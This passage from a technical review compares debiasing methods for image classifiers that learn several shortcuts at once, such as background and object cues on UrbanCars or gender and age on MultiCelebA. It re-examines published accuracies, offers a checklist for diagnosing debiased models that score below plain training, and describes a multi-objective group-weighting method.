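| DebiAN | 98.0 | −14.9 | −10.5 | −69.0 | 74.8 |

With the epoch-1 reference, JTT and EIIL both narrowed the background gap and widened the object gap. Accuracy on images where only the object was conflicting fell from 86.4% to 82.6% with JTT and to 70.8% with EIIL. EIIL's background and object gaps almost match those of GroupDRO with true background labels (−4.2 and −26.9), so the environments it inferred probably worked much like background labels.

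With the epoch-2 reference, accuracy fell instead on images where only the background was conflicting, from 82.3% to 71.3% with JTT and to 74.0% with EIIL. Li and colleagues attribute this to the network's growing use of the object, which made object labels easier to infer. That can only be part of the explanation, because the epoch-2 network relied on the background just as heavily. Early training is also noisy, and the order in which the network learns the two attributes could differ between runs. One extra epoch changed which images lost accuracy, and a developer without attribute labels could not have detected the change.

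All these methods raised accuracy where both attributes were conflicting, and none had lower joint-unbiased accuracy than plain training. However, as in the augmentation tests, they relied on validation labels for both attributes, and the paper gives no error bars.

DebiAN changed almost nothing. The limit on its weights may be one reason, since even perfect discovery would have left the background strongly predictive.

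On ImageNet, where the methods retrained only the last layer, LfF, JTT and DebiAN also had little effect. The overall watermark gap widened by at most one point and the background gap by less than half a point. EIIL lowered accuracy on watermarked images to 38.1%, from 51.0% with plain training, and on ordinary images to 71.6%, from 76.4%. Its texture gap narrowed only because accuracy on ordinary images fell, since it was also slightly less accurate than plain training on restyled images.

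### Multi-Color MNIST

Multi-Color MNIST, which Li, Hoogs and Xu introduced with DebiAN, separates the two shortcuts more clearly. Each image shows a handwritten digit on a background whose left and right halves have different colours. In training, the left colour matches the digit's usual one in 99% of images, and the right colour does in 95%. The test set has equal numbers of aligned and conflicting images for each side's colour.

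In each group name below, the first letter stands for the left colour and the second for the right. PGI (predictive group invariance) infers groups much as EIIL does, then penalises differences between the model's predictions across those groups. The last row comes from a separate 2024 experiment.

| Method | GG | GC | CG | CC | Joint-unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training (2022) | 100.0 | 97.1 | 27.5 | 5.2 | 57.4 |
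| LfF | 99.6 | 4.7 | 98.6 | 5.1 | 52.0 |
| EIIL | 100.0 | 97.2 | 70.8 | 10.9 | 69.7 |
| PGI | 98.6 | 82.6 | 26.6 | 9.5 | 54.3 |
| DebiAN | 100.0 | 95.6 | 76.5 | 16.0 | 72.0 |
| Plain training by Kim and colleagues (2024) | 100.0 | 96.5 | 79.5 | 20.8 | 74.2 |

LfF replaced one shortcut with the other. Its accuracy rose from 27.5% to 98.6% on images where only the left colour was conflicting, and fell from 97.1% to 4.7% on images where only the right colour was. This last figure is below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits, so the network's predictions depended almost entirely on the right colour.

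The LfF reference model had learned only the left colour. When Li, Hoogs and Xu used it to tell aligned images from conflicting ones, it was 100% accurate for the left colour throughout training and 50% accurate, no better than chance, for the right. This is consistent with the condition from Fazla and Hashemi. If the two colours are equally easy to see, the factor 2α − 1 is 0.98 for the left colour and 0.90 for the right, so the model should learn the left colour first.

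DebiAN's discoverer detected both colours with about 60–70% accuracy at the end of the first epoch, but its accuracy then fell towards 50% for both. Li, Hoogs and Xu interpret the decline as a sign that the classifier had stopped using the colours. The group accuracies don't fully support this, because the final classifier was right on only 16.0% of images where both colours were conflicting. DebiAN corrected for more than one shortcut, but much of the classifier's reliance on colour remained. Without the penalty against one-sided groups, joint-unbiased accuracy was slightly lower, at 70.6%.

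The two plain-training rows differ by almost 17 points, so how the other methods compare with plain training depends on which row is used. Kim and colleagues trained their own plain network but copied the 2022 scores for LfF, EIIL, PGI and DebiAN into the same table. Comparing LfF's 52.0% with their 74.2% would suggest a loss of 22 points, but the loss in the original experiment was 5.4. EIIL and DebiAN were both more than 12 points above plain training in 2022, but both are below the 2024 baseline. Most of the difference between the baselines comes from images where only the left colour was conflicting (27.5% in 2022, 79.5% in 2024). Until someone runs all the methods under the same settings, only LfF's exchange of one colour for the other is clear, because no difference in baseline could explain an accuracy of 4.7%.

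LfF can do better than plain training with two bias attributes. On MultiCelebA in 2024, it averaged 75.8%, against 63.8% for plain training. DebiAN also had some success on real faces when Li, Hoogs and Xu trained classifiers to recognise gender, with lipstick and heavy makeup as bias attributes. Worst-group accuracy for lipstick was 61.7% with DebiAN, 55.3% with LfF and 53.9% with plain training. They tested each attribute separately, so the results cannot show whether accuracy fell on images where only one of the two attributes conflicted with its usual link to gender.

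### The 2026 reruns on UrbanCars

Alavi reran EIIL and JTT and added several newer methods that need no attribute labels for training:

- **SPARE** (2024) clusters the images of each class by the network's early outputs, then samples small clusters more often.
- **Sebra** is a further debiasing method, which Alavi ran with its official code.
- **CSI**, a baseline in Alavi's own study, trains one network to make edits that change the classifier's predictions, and uses CLIP to reject edits that alter the main object.
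- **ShortcutProbe** (2025) searches a trained network's features for directions that act as shortcuts, then retrains the last layer so that it predicts well from the full features but badly from those directions alone.

The results are averages over three runs. "Extra labels" means labels on held-out images, beyond the class labels of the training set.

| Method | Extra labels | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Worst-group accuracy | Joint-unbiased accuracy |
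|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | None | 98.5 | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0 | 78.8 |
| EIIL | None | 98.0 | −7.2 | −10.1 | −55.9 | 25.1 | 80.0 |
| SPARE, shared optimiser | None | 98.3 | −8.4 | −8.7 | −59.1 | 22.9 | 79.5 |
| SPARE, own optimiser | None | 98.0 | −7.3 | −6.1 | −45.4 | 32.3 | 83.5 |
| CSI | None | 97.9 | −8.0 | −8.7 | −52.3 | 24.0 | 80.9 |
| Sebra | None | 91.9 | −3.8 | −14.8 | −23.2 | 60.3 | 81.7 |
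| ShortcutProbe | Class | 94.3 | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 | 88.5 | 92.1 |
| JTT | Class and both attributes | 92.2 | −1.2 | −16.4 | −16.5 | 71.2 | 83.9 |

In the 2026 rerun, EIIL no longer widened either gap, mainly because it hardly changed the model. Swapping the background changed 21.2% of the model's predictions, compared with 22.9% for plain training. Where both attributes were conflicting, EIIL with an epoch-1 reference raised accuracy by 22 points in 2023, but the rise in 2026 was five points. The rerun is therefore weak evidence that EIIL can correct one shortcut without harming accuracy on the other.

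JTT's gaps, discussed earlier, show the 2023 pattern again, more strongly. Sebra's averages look similar, but its object gap had a standard deviation of 8.0 points across runs, so its widening may be noise. Alavi did not rerun LfF or DebiAN.

### What could explain the difference

The stopping rule is a likely reason for EIIL's weaker effect. In 2023, every method stopped at the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images labelled for both attributes. In 2026, JTT still used this rule, but EIIL trained for the full 100 epochs. EIIL's last step is GroupDRO, which loses its effect once a network has fitted the training images, and Alavi applied only a light penalty on large weights. In the same study, GroupDRO with true attribute labels and validation-based stopping reached 80.5% worst-group accuracy. It differed from EIIL in both training labels and stopping rule, so the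 comparison cannot separate their effects.

The optimiser, meaning the training algorithm and its settings, also matters for methods that depend on what a network learns early, because it affects the speed of learning. Alavi used the same optimiser for every method on a given dataset and did not tune the baselines separately. Under these settings, the network's early outputs did not separate the minority groups well enough for SPARE. With the settings from SPARE's own paper, its accuracy on examples where both attributes were conflicting rose from 39.2% to 52.6%. But on CelebA, the same change cut SPARE's worst-group accuracy from 45.4% to 20.6%.

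Plain training had a much smaller background gap on the rebuilt dataset, but nearly the same object gap. With the two shortcuts closer in strength, a reference model from early in training might separate them less cleanly. Apart from the test of SPARE's optimiser, neither study varied these factors one at a time.

ShortcutProbe's 88.5% on UrbanCars needs a different explanation, and most of the gain could come from balanced validation data. The method retrains the last layer on half of the validation set, and that set has equal numbers of images in every group. It uses no attribute labels, but it trains on data that someone has already balanced to remove both correlations. DFR, which also relies on balanced validation images, reached 86.9% in the same study.

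Other results partly support this. On Spawrious, a set of generated dog images in which breed is correlated with location, Alavi's validation images had the same skew as the training images. ShortcutProbe's worst-group accuracy was 55.1% on one version, the same as plain training, and 32.7% on the other, where plain training scored 34.1%. But on CelebA, whose validation set is also skewed, ShortcutProbe raised worst-group accuracy from 44.8% to 82.4%, so balanced data is not always necessary. A developer considering ShortcutProbe for several attributes should test it with a validation set as skewed as the one they expect to have in practice.

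### Other recent tests with several attributes

JTT did better on Alavi's bird photographs with background and watermark shortcuts, where its worst-group accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 66.5% for plain training. It failed on the cat and dog images with four planted shortcuts, scoring 0.2%. With each shortcut aligned in 95% of the 8,000 training images, the expected number of images on which all four conflict is 0.05, so the training set probably contains none for JTT to give more weight to.

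Fazla and Hashemi's 2026 method selects a small training set instead of changing the weights. It first trains a biased network, giving more weight after each epoch to the images with the lowest loss. It then freezes that network and trains a second one to predict what the first cannot. The first network's loss estimates how hard an image's spurious features are, and the second network's loss estimates how hard its core features are. The method keeps images on which the biased network has a high loss, then uses the second network's losses to choose the rest of the set from the other images.

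A network trained on 10% of the images chosen this way reached 84.3% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars-B, a version of UrbanCars. Plain training with balanced classes scored 66.0% on the full training set, and DFR scored 77.5%. The result is limited evidence about side effects because the paper assumes one spurious attribute with two values and defines worst-group accuracy over the four combinations of that attribute and the label. Plain training scored far lower in Alavi's tests, with 20.0% in the worst of eight groups, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

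A fully trained network's mistakes on held-out images may reveal several shortcuts better than an early network's mistakes on training images. For each class in UrbanCars, Alavi collected up to 200 validation images that the plainly trained network misclassified or was least sure about. The background was conflicting in 75–77% of them and the object in 73–80%, compared with 50% for each under random selection. At least half must have been conflicting on both, twice the share expected by chance. Alavi's method, PEEL, can use such images to suggest which attributes to edit.

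This works best when the held-out set contains enough conflicting images. On the birds with watermarks, the background was conflicting in only 10–13% of the collected images and the watermark in 15–26%. A developer using any of these methods can check which shortcuts the reference model has picked up by labelling each suspected attribute in a sample of the flagged images and in a random sample of the same size. If only one attribute is conflicting much more often in the flagged sample than in the random one, the method is likely to correct only that attribute.

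## Why debiasing methods can score below plain training

On UrbanCars, every method that inferred the shortcuts from a biased model scored at least as well as plain training when all groups counted equally. On MultiCelebA, two methods clearly had lower average scores than plain training, and a third may have. Kim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that correcting one shortcut interfered with correcting the other. Too little data, unstable training and the choice of retraining data can also lower scores, and some of these explanations have stronger evidence than interference does.

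### The MultiCelebA results

Kim and colleagues compared plain training with nine existing methods on MultiCelebA, where only 150 training images conflict on both gender and age. The nine include upsampling, which repeats images from small groups until every group appears equally often, and LISA, which blends pairs of images that share either their label or their bias attributes, but not both.

The table gives averages over three runs, with the standard deviation of the joint-unbiased accuracy. "Labels" marks the methods trained with both gender and age labels.

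| Method | Labels | In-distribution accuracy | GG | GC | CG | CC | Joint-unbiased accuracy as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | No | 97.0 | 98.2 | 89.2 | 58.2 | 19.0 | 63.8 ± 1.2 |
| LfF | No | 81.9 | 79.8 | 71.7 | 80.2 | 71.5 | 75.8 ± 0.5 |
| JTT | No | 78.7 | 76.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 51.9 | 64.7 ± 3.2 |
| DebiAN | No | 66.8 | 64.4 | 63.6 | 49.8 | 45.5 | 55.8 ± 11.7 |
| Upsampling | Yes | 82.6 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 76.7 | 75.6 | 78.3 ± 0.8 |
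| Upweighting | Yes | 83.4 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 78.7 | 79.4 ± 3.4 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 83.5 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 74.6 | 78.4 ± 0.7 |
| SUBG | Yes | 80.3 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 78.0 | 77.7 ± 0.6 |
| LISA | Yes | 84.5 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 79.8 | 77.6 | 80.9 ± 0.2 |
| DFR | Yes | 85.5 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 46.7 | 28.5 | 62.5 ± 0.6 |

Apart from DFR, every method that used attribute labels averaged at least 77.7%. These methods lost 15 to 21 points in GG and gained 56 to 60 in CC, so a method can correct both shortcuts on this dataset without lowering the average. Kim and colleagues' method, described in the next section, averaged 82.9%.

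LfF reached 75.8% without any attribute labels. Its accuracy was the same whether gender was aligned or conflicting, but about eight points lower when age was conflicting. Accuracy in GC fell from 89.2% to 71.7%, as expected once gender no longer offset a misleading age. The gains in CG and CC were much larger, so a drop like this does not by itself make a method less accurate than plain training.

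### Two figures for plain training

The four group accuracies for plain training average 66.2%, but the published average is 63.8%. For JTT, the groups average 63.5% and the published average is 64.7%. The published average matches the groups in every other row. JTT is 0.9 points above plain training by the published averages but 2.7 points below it by the group accuracies. JTT's runs varied by more than either difference, so neither comparison shows which method is more accurate.

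A copying error could explain the figure for plain training. Kim and colleagues also tested the same models on images grouped by three attributes, and they report the same average for plain training there, 63.8 ± 1.2. The other methods reported in both tests scored 1.2 to 5.1 points lower with three attributes than with two. If 63.8% belongs to the three-attribute test, plain training fell by 2.4 points, which is within that range.

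An earlier version of the experiment helps with the comparison. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Multiple Biases through the Lens of Multi-task Learning*, reported the same scores for LfF, DebiAN and DFR, but different ones for plain training and JTT:

| | Plain training, 2023 | Plain training, 2024 | JTT, 2023 | JTT, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 91.0 | 98.2 | 73.4 | 76.1 |
| GC | 84.4 | 89.2 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
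| CG | 50.1 | 58.2 | 60.2 | 65.1 |
| CC | 30.3 | 19.0 | 52.1 | 51.9 |
| Published average | 63.9 | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Mean of the four groups | 63.9 | 66.2 | 61.1 | 63.5 |

Judging by the group accuracies, JTT was nearly three points behind in both versions. The change of baseline also explains why the 2024 paper says DFR was less accurate than plain training in both CG and CC. That was true of the 2023 figures, but in the 2024 table DFR is more accurate in CC, with 28.5% against 19.0% for plain training.

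DFR and DebiAN score below plain training whether its published or recalculated average is right. DFR is 1.3 points below the published average, which could easily be noise with three runs, and 3.6 points below the recalculated one, which is harder to attribute to noise. DebiAN is 8 or 10 points below, but its runs varied so much that even this gap is uncertain.

### The conflict hypothesis

Based on the group accuracies, Kim and colleagues proposed that "this performance degradation stems from conflicts between the removal of different spurious correlations". JTT's accuracy varied across all four groups, so they inferred that it still used both gender and age. DebiAN did better in GG and GC than in CG and CC, so they concluded that it had partly corrected for age but not for gender.

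The experiments did not test the hypothesis in isolation. That would require correcting for gender alone, for age alone and then for both, with everything else the same. Each method had labels for both attributes or for neither.

Group accuracies give a rough check of whether a method has removed one shortcut and left the other. If it has, the remaining shortcut should lower accuracy more than before. In the worked example of the margin rule, removing gender doubled the drop caused by a conflicting age, from 50 to 100 points. On UrbanCars, GroupDRO with labels for the background alone increased the drop caused by a conflicting object from about 33 to 40 points. The table gives the same calculation for MultiCelebA. Each drop is the mean accuracy of the two groups aligned on an attribute minus that of the two groups conflicting on it.

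| Method | Drop when gender conflicts | Drop when age conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 55.1 | 24.1 |
| JTT | 10.0 | 14.3 |
| DebiAN | 16.4 | 2.6 |
| DFR | 49.9 | 13.0 |

None of the three low-scoring methods increased the drop for either age or gender. DFR comes closest to the expected pattern. It roughly halved the drop for age, barely changed the drop for gender, and lost 11.5 points of accuracy in CG, where an aligned age had been offsetting a misleading gender. But correcting for age should also have raised accuracy in GC, where it fell by 5.6 points.

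DebiAN's largest loss, 34 points, was in GG, where both attributes match the correct label. JTT lost 22 points there. Some loss is normal in this group, because a model that relies on the shortcuts can get the label right even when it misjudges the cheekbones. But methods that corrected for both attributes still scored 77–83% in GG, compared with 64.4% for DebiAN, so something other than losing the shortcuts must have made DebiAN worse at the task.

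The hypothesis is more convincing for experiments that corrected a single known attribute, such as the UrbanCars tests that used one set of labels. On MultiCelebA, it is at most a partial explanation.

### Too few images that conflict on both attributes

When a method balances two attributes together, the rarest combination can limit how much data it uses. The clearest example is UrbanCars, where Li and colleagues (2023) gave four methods labels for both the background and the object. The joint-unbiased accuracies are calculated from the published gaps.

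| Method | In-distribution accuracy | GG | GC | CG | CC | Joint-unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 97.6 | 99.2 | 86.4 | 82.3 | 28.4 | 74.1 |
| GroupDRO | 91.6 | 92.4 | 88.0 | 80.7 | 75.2 | 84.1 |
| DI | 89.0 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 88.3 |
| SUBG | 71.1 | 71.4 | 70.8 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 68.3 |
| DFR | 89.7 | 90.7 | 82.8 | 79.0 | 44.5 | 74.3 |

SUBG scored about six points below plain training even though it removed most of the effect of both shortcuts. Its accuracy was similarly low in all four groups. Only about 10 training images in each class conflict on both attributes, so SUBG kept about 80 images out of 8,000.

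DI had the same labels as SUBG but kept all the images, and it averaged 88.3% with almost no difference between groups. The two methods differ in more than the amount of data, but DI's result shows that a method can correct both shortcuts without scoring as low as SUBG.

Scarcity is a weaker explanation for the low scores on MultiCelebA. JTT and DebiAN discard no images, and SUBG averaged 77.7% after training on only 320. Kim and colleagues also tested SUBG with the four alignment groups balanced but not the classes within them. The smallest group then had 150 images instead of 40, so SUBG could keep about 600. Its average still fell to 73.3%, and the extra images did not make up for the loss of class balance.

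A small group can also cause trouble for methods that keep every image, because a network soon memorises its images. Kim and colleagues tracked GroupDRO's weights on MultiCelebA and found that the weights of both CC groups fell during training. They fell because the network had low training loss on these few images, even though its accuracy on new images of the same kind was still the lowest of any group. Upweighting, which keeps its weights fixed, averaged one point more than GroupDRO, but its standard deviation was 3.4 points, so the difference is too small to show that the falling weights hurt performance.

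### More attribute labels on Biased MNIST

If a method scores badly because it has labels for only some of the shortcuts, adding labels for the others should help. Shrestha and colleagues tested this in 2021 on Biased MNIST. Each image is a three-by-three grid with the digit in one cell. The seven bias attributes are the digit's colour and position, the background colour, the type and colour of a texture, and the shape and colour of distracting objects in the other cells. Each attribute has ten possible values, and in 70% of the training images it takes the one paired with the digit. In the test images, the attributes are unrelated to the digit.

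The table compares these results with the usual CelebA task. On Biased MNIST, methods that use attribute labels were given labels for one attribute at a time, and the score is the average over the seven choices of attribute. Three methods are new here. RUBi trains a second branch to predict the label from the bias attribute alone and gives more weight to examples where that branch fails. LNL penalises the network if another classifier can recover the attribute from the network's features. IRM uses the invariant risk minimisation penalty described with EIIL, but with the true groups.

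| Method | Uses attribute labels | CelebA, one attribute | Biased MNIST, seven attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | No | 80.3 | 42.0 |
| Group upweighting | Yes | 87.4 | 30.1 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 88.5 | 27.2 |
| RUBi | Yes | 87.2 | 38.9 |
| LNL | Yes | 79.2 | 40.6 |
| IRM | Yes | 79.8 | 38.7 |
| LfF | No | 77.8 | 56.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6 | 41.3 |

All five methods given attribute labels scored below plain training on Biased MNIST. With group upweighting, GroupDRO and RUBi, accuracy differed little between aligned and conflicting images for the labeled attribute, but differed greatly for the other six. This is consistent with a conflict between attributes, since a model that stops using one cue can still make errors by relying on the other six.

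Shrestha and colleagues then added labels one attribute at a time, starting with those that plain training had exploited most. Every method that used the labels scored below plain training at every step, even when all seven attributes were labelled, so missing labels cannot fully explain the gap. GroupDRO, RUBi and IRM became less accurate as they received more labels, but group upweighting and LNL did not.

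The number of combinations is a more likely cause. Ten digits and seven attributes with ten values each give 100 million possible groups, almost all of them empty. Group upweighting gives every group with at least one image the same total weight, but it can't upweight empty groups. With 60,000 training images, as in the original MNIST, each attribute would still take its usual value in about 59% of the weighted data, down from 70% but far above the 10% that would make it uninformative. Even with labels for every attribute, group upweighting would therefore weaken the seven correlations without removing any of them.

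GroupDRO also did much worse than plain training on GQA-OOD, a set of questions about photographs, when it divided the data into many groups. Plain training averaged 44.8% over common and rare answers. GroupDRO scored 46.9% with two groups, common and rare, but 10.8%, 28.6% and 19.4% with 115, 1,833 and 133,328 groups. Accuracy did not fall steadily as the number of groups grew, and each figure comes from a single run.

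Poor settings could also explain the low scores. GroupDRO usually needs a strong penalty on large weights, but on Biased MNIST the best settings for every method included only a very light one. Shrestha and colleagues tried stronger penalties, but these lowered accuracy on both aligned and conflicting images.

The CelebA results are a simpler objection to the conflict hypothesis. The dataset has only one bias attribute, so there was no second correction to conflict with, yet LNL, IRM and LfF all scored slightly below plain training. These were also single runs, and the differences were at most 2.5 points.

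### Unstable training and over-correction

DebiAN's in-distribution accuracy on MultiCelebA averaged 66.8% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 34.1 points. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so at least one run scored about 32% or less on a task where guessing gives 50%. An average that includes such a run is weak evidence of how the method performs when training succeeds.

Such a low score on mostly aligned images means the model tended to choose the label opposite to the one the shortcuts suggested. Reweighting can cause this if it gives the conflicting images too much weight. On MultiCelebA, where each attribute is aligned in 95.3% of the images, multiplying the weight of the conflicting images by about 20 would make the attribute uninformative, and a larger factor would reverse the correlation. Kim and colleagues searched factors of up to 100 for JTT. But DebiAN's weights differ by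 a factor of two at most, far too little to reverse a correlation this strong, so its failed run was probably due to a problem with training or tuning.

An experiment in *BiasEdit* (2026) is a more likely case of over-correction. Seo, Park and colleagues rebuilt CelebA so that smiling was correlated with being female and being young. They compared their image-editing method with plain training and seven other methods, none of which had attribute labels.

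| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 96.6 | 46.9 |
| LfF | 62.2 | 51.1 |
| LfF+BE | 38.2 | 34.8 |
| SoftCon | 96.9 | 51.8 |
| DeNetDM | 96.2 | 47.6 |
| DFA | 79.6 | 53.8 |
| SelecMix | 79.8 | 50.4 |
| BiasAdv | 95.6 | 46.3 |
| BiasEdit | 96.5 | 63.4 |

LfF+BE scored 12 points below plain training in the worst group. Its in-distribution accuracy was 38.2%, so reversing every prediction would have raised it to 61.8%. The worst group may therefore have been one in which both attributes were aligned, but the paper does not give accuracies for each group. It also gives no joint-unbiased accuracy for this test, and no error bars, so BiasAdv's shortfall of less than a point could be noise.

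LfF+BE also over-corrected when there was only one bias attribute. Seo and colleagues trained it on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. It correctly classified 63.1% of test images with a conflicting background, but only 48.4% of those with an aligned one. The average was 55.7%, below the 58.4% of plain training. LfF+BE also averaged less than plain training on two other datasets with one attribute, faces and pets. None of these training sets contained conflicting images, so the method had no real exceptions to learn from and must have given extra weight to images that were unusual in some other way. So if a method scores below plain training on data with two bias attributes, that alone is not evidence that the two corrections conflicted.

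### The data that DFR used for retraining

DFR normally retrains the last layer on held-out images with equal numbers from each group. To keep the comparison fair, Kim and colleagues instead used a balanced subset of the training images, which the rest of the network had already learned from. If the network had memorised the rare images, their features would already separate the classes, and retraining the last layer would do little to reduce its reliance on gender.

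Results on UrbanCars support this explanation. DFR scored 44.5% in CC in 2023, and Kim and colleagues list that result as one that used training images. In Alavi's 2026 tests, DFR retrained on balanced validation images and reached 86.9% in the worst of the eight groups. Alavi also rebuilt the dataset and used different settings, so the retraining data may not account for the whole 42-point difference. However, the plain-training baseline changed far less between the two studies.

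Retraining on the training set can work when there is one bias attribute. On the original Waterbirds, Kim and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% for this version of DFR, compared with 63.7% for plain training. The smallest group there has 56 images, not many more than the 40 in MultiCelebA, so a small balanced subset is not always a problem. Kim and colleagues concluded that features from plain training are insufficient when there are several biases. Retraining the last layer of the same MultiCelebA network on balanced held-out images would show whether the features or the retraining data caused the low accuracy.

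### How the baseline was tuned

In 2024, Kim and colleagues chose the settings of every debiasing method by its worst-group accuracy on validation images, but exempted plain training. They described no such exemption in 2023, when plain training was less accurate in every group except CC and its average was 2.2 points lower than in 2024. If the exemption explains the change, selecting for worst-group accuracy lowered the debiasing methods' average accuracy but not that of the 2024 baseline. DFR's average was 3.6 points below the 2024 baseline but only 1.4 points below the 2023 baseline, so model selection could account for more than half of the 3.6-point gap.

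Most of the methods scored higher than plain training on worst-group accuracy, the measure used for tuning. The 2023 version reports this accuracy over the eight combinations of cheekbones, gender and age. Plain training scored 23.9%, DebiAN 25.7%, JTT 49.6% and LfF 66.8%. Only DFR scored lower than plain training, at 12.3%.

A larger comparison confirms that a carefully tuned baseline is hard to beat. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared plain training with 13 other methods on seven image datasets. They tuned the optimiser, learning rate and weight penalty for every method on every dataset. GroupDRO lowered accuracy for both groups on five of the seven datasets. DFR raised accuracy for both groups on all seven validation sets, but on only two of the test sets. RandAugment, a general-purpose augmentation method,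 raised accuracy for both groups on all seven test sets.

Each dataset in this benchmark had one sensitive attribute, so the results show that debiasing can lower accuracy without any conflict between attributes. They do not show that tuning can replace debiasing when a shortcut is strong. On Waterbirds, DFR averaged 89.8% and plain training 85.6%. Tan and colleagues also scored how similarly a model treated birds of the same type on different backgrounds, with 100 meaning no difference. DFR scored 97.8 and plain training 66.5. Most of the benchmark's accuracy figures group images by the attribute alone, so each group contains both classes, which can hide differences between backgrounds.

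### Diagnosing a score below plain training

A developer whose debiased model scores below plain training can work through these checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Recalculate both averages from the group accuracies, and use a baseline from the same study with the same data and network.
2. Look at each run separately. If one run has failed, repeat the experiment before interpreting the average.
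3. Compare aligned and conflicting images. If the model does better on the conflicting ones, the correction has probably gone too far, and the extra weight on those images should be reduced.
4. Check whether accuracy is low in every group, including GG. If it is, count the images that the method really used. Plain training on a random sample of the same size will show how much accuracy the loss of data costs.
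5. Count the combinations of label and attribute values that have few or no training images. If any are empty, the developer will need new or edited images, or fewer attributes.
6. If the method retrains the last layer, repeat this step with balanced images that the network has not seen.
7. Tune plain training and the debiasing method with the same validation labels, the same selection measure and a similar number of trials.
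8. Correct for each attribute alone, then for both together, using the same method and the same number of images. A conflict is the likely cause if correcting for one attribute lowers accuracy where only the other misleads, and correcting for both restores it.

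## Methods that correct all the shortcuts together

A method that corrects several shortcuts in one training run needs information about all of them. Some methods get it from attribute labels on every training image. Others use edits that change each attribute, and the newest work uses additional models to identify which edits to try.

### Group weights that cancel the shortcuts

Kim and colleagues' 2024 method needs labels for every bias attribute. It divides the training images into the alignment groups GG, GC, CG and CC. Each group contains both faces with high cheekbones and faces with low cheekbones, so a network can't do well in a group by always predicting the same label. In GroupDRO, by contrast, each group contains only one class.

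Relying on gender lowers a network's loss in groups GG and GC but raises it in CG and CC. Only a rule based on the cheekbones lowers the loss in all four. If the groups' losses pull the network's parameters in different directions, the network is probably learning a shortcut.

As a simplified example, suppose a model has one weight per feature, and every group pulls on each weight with a strength of 1. All four groups pull the cheekbone weight up. GG and GC pull the gender weight up, while CG and CC pull it down. Plain training counts each group by its size, so the net pull on gender is 0.953 − 0.047 = 0.906, almost as strong as the pull on the cheekbones. If the groups count equally, the pulls on gender cancel, and so do the pulls on age.

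In a real network the pulls differ in strength and change during training, so the method keeps adjusting the group weights. Let L_n(θ) be the average loss in group n and w_n the group's weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and training minimises the weighted sum of the group losses.

The aim is a network that is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no change could lower one group's loss without raising another's. For smooth losses, such a network must satisfy the condition of *Pareto stationarity*, which holds if some set of weights makes the groups' gradients cancel:

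$$\sum_n w_n \nabla_\theta L_n(\theta) = 0, \qquad w_n \ge 0, \qquad \sum_n w_n = 1$$

An older algorithm, multi-gradient descent (MGDA), works towards this by choosing the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. In the illustration, the combined pull is shortest when the pulls on gender and age cancel. Kim and colleagues add the weighted loss itself, so their weights minimise

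$$\sum_n w_n L_n(\theta) + \lambda \left\lVert \sum_n w_n \nabla_\theta L_n(\theta) \right\rVert^2$$

Training repeats three steps:

1. Update the network several times on the weighted loss, using batches with equal numbers of images from each group.
2. Change the group weights slightly, in the direction that lowers the expression above.
3. Raise λ in proportion to the squared length of the combined gradient.

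λ starts at zero and can only grow, so the stationarity condition matters more as training goes on.

The loss term shifts weight towards groups with a *low* loss, the opposite of what GroupDRO does. Kim and colleagues argue that this helps because the network memorises the few CC images. CC then has the lowest training loss and gains weight, whereas GroupDRO reduced its weight. The argument depends on memorisation, because the same term would favour the easy groups if the rare images stayed hard throughout training.

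### Results of the multi-objective method

On MultiCelebA, the method reached 82.9% joint-unbiased accuracy, compared with 79.4% for simple upweighting. Upweighting's accuracy varied by 3.4 points between runs, so LISA, at 80.9 ± 0.2%, is the more informative comparison. The table below shows what each part of the method contributed.

| How the group weights are set | GG | GC | CG | CC | Joint-unbiased accuracy |
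|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | 79.6 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 78.4 | 79.2 ± 1.4 |
| Loss term only | 76.4 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 78.0 | 77.3 ± 0.6 |
| Gradient term only (MGDA) | 81.6 | 85.1 | 80.1 | 82.3 | 82.3 ± 0.4 |
| Both terms | 82.4 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.9 ± 0.2 |

Most of the gain over fixed weights came from MGDA. The loss term lowered accuracy when used alone and added only 0.6 points to MGDA, which could be noise with three runs. The number of network updates between weight changes made almost no difference.

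The choice of groups seems to matter too. With groups defined by label and attribute value, the method averaged 79.2% instead of 82.9%. However, those results are within 0.2 points of the "fixed and equal" row in every group, with the same standard deviations. Separate experiments would rarely agree so closely, so one of the rows may be a copying error.

Kim and colleagues also tested the networks with a third bias attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open, which was not labelled in training. The multi-objective method averaged 78.4% over the eight groups, ahead of LISA (75.9%) and upweighting (75.8%). But it scored 70.0% on images where all three attributes conflicted, about 13 points lower than on images where gender and age conflicted. The other methods that balance or reweight the groups lost 12 to 15 points in the same comparison, as did LISA. The multi-objective method kept its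 lead, but it gave no special protection against the unlabelled shortcut. Because training still used four groups, the test does not show how well the algorithm would handle eight.

On UrbanCars, the method scored 87.6% in CC, against 80.8% for LISA and 75.2% for GroupDRO, but the paper gives no accuracy for GC or CG and no error bars. On Multi-Color MNIST, the method averaged 80.0 ± 2.0 and GroupDRO averaged 78.7 ± 2.7, a difference too small to show which is better.

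The main drawback is that every training image needs a label for every attribute. Each added attribute also doubles the number of groups and leaves fewer images in the smallest one. Kim and colleagues suggest using existing techniques to predict some of the labels, but they did not test this.

### One output layer for each augmentation

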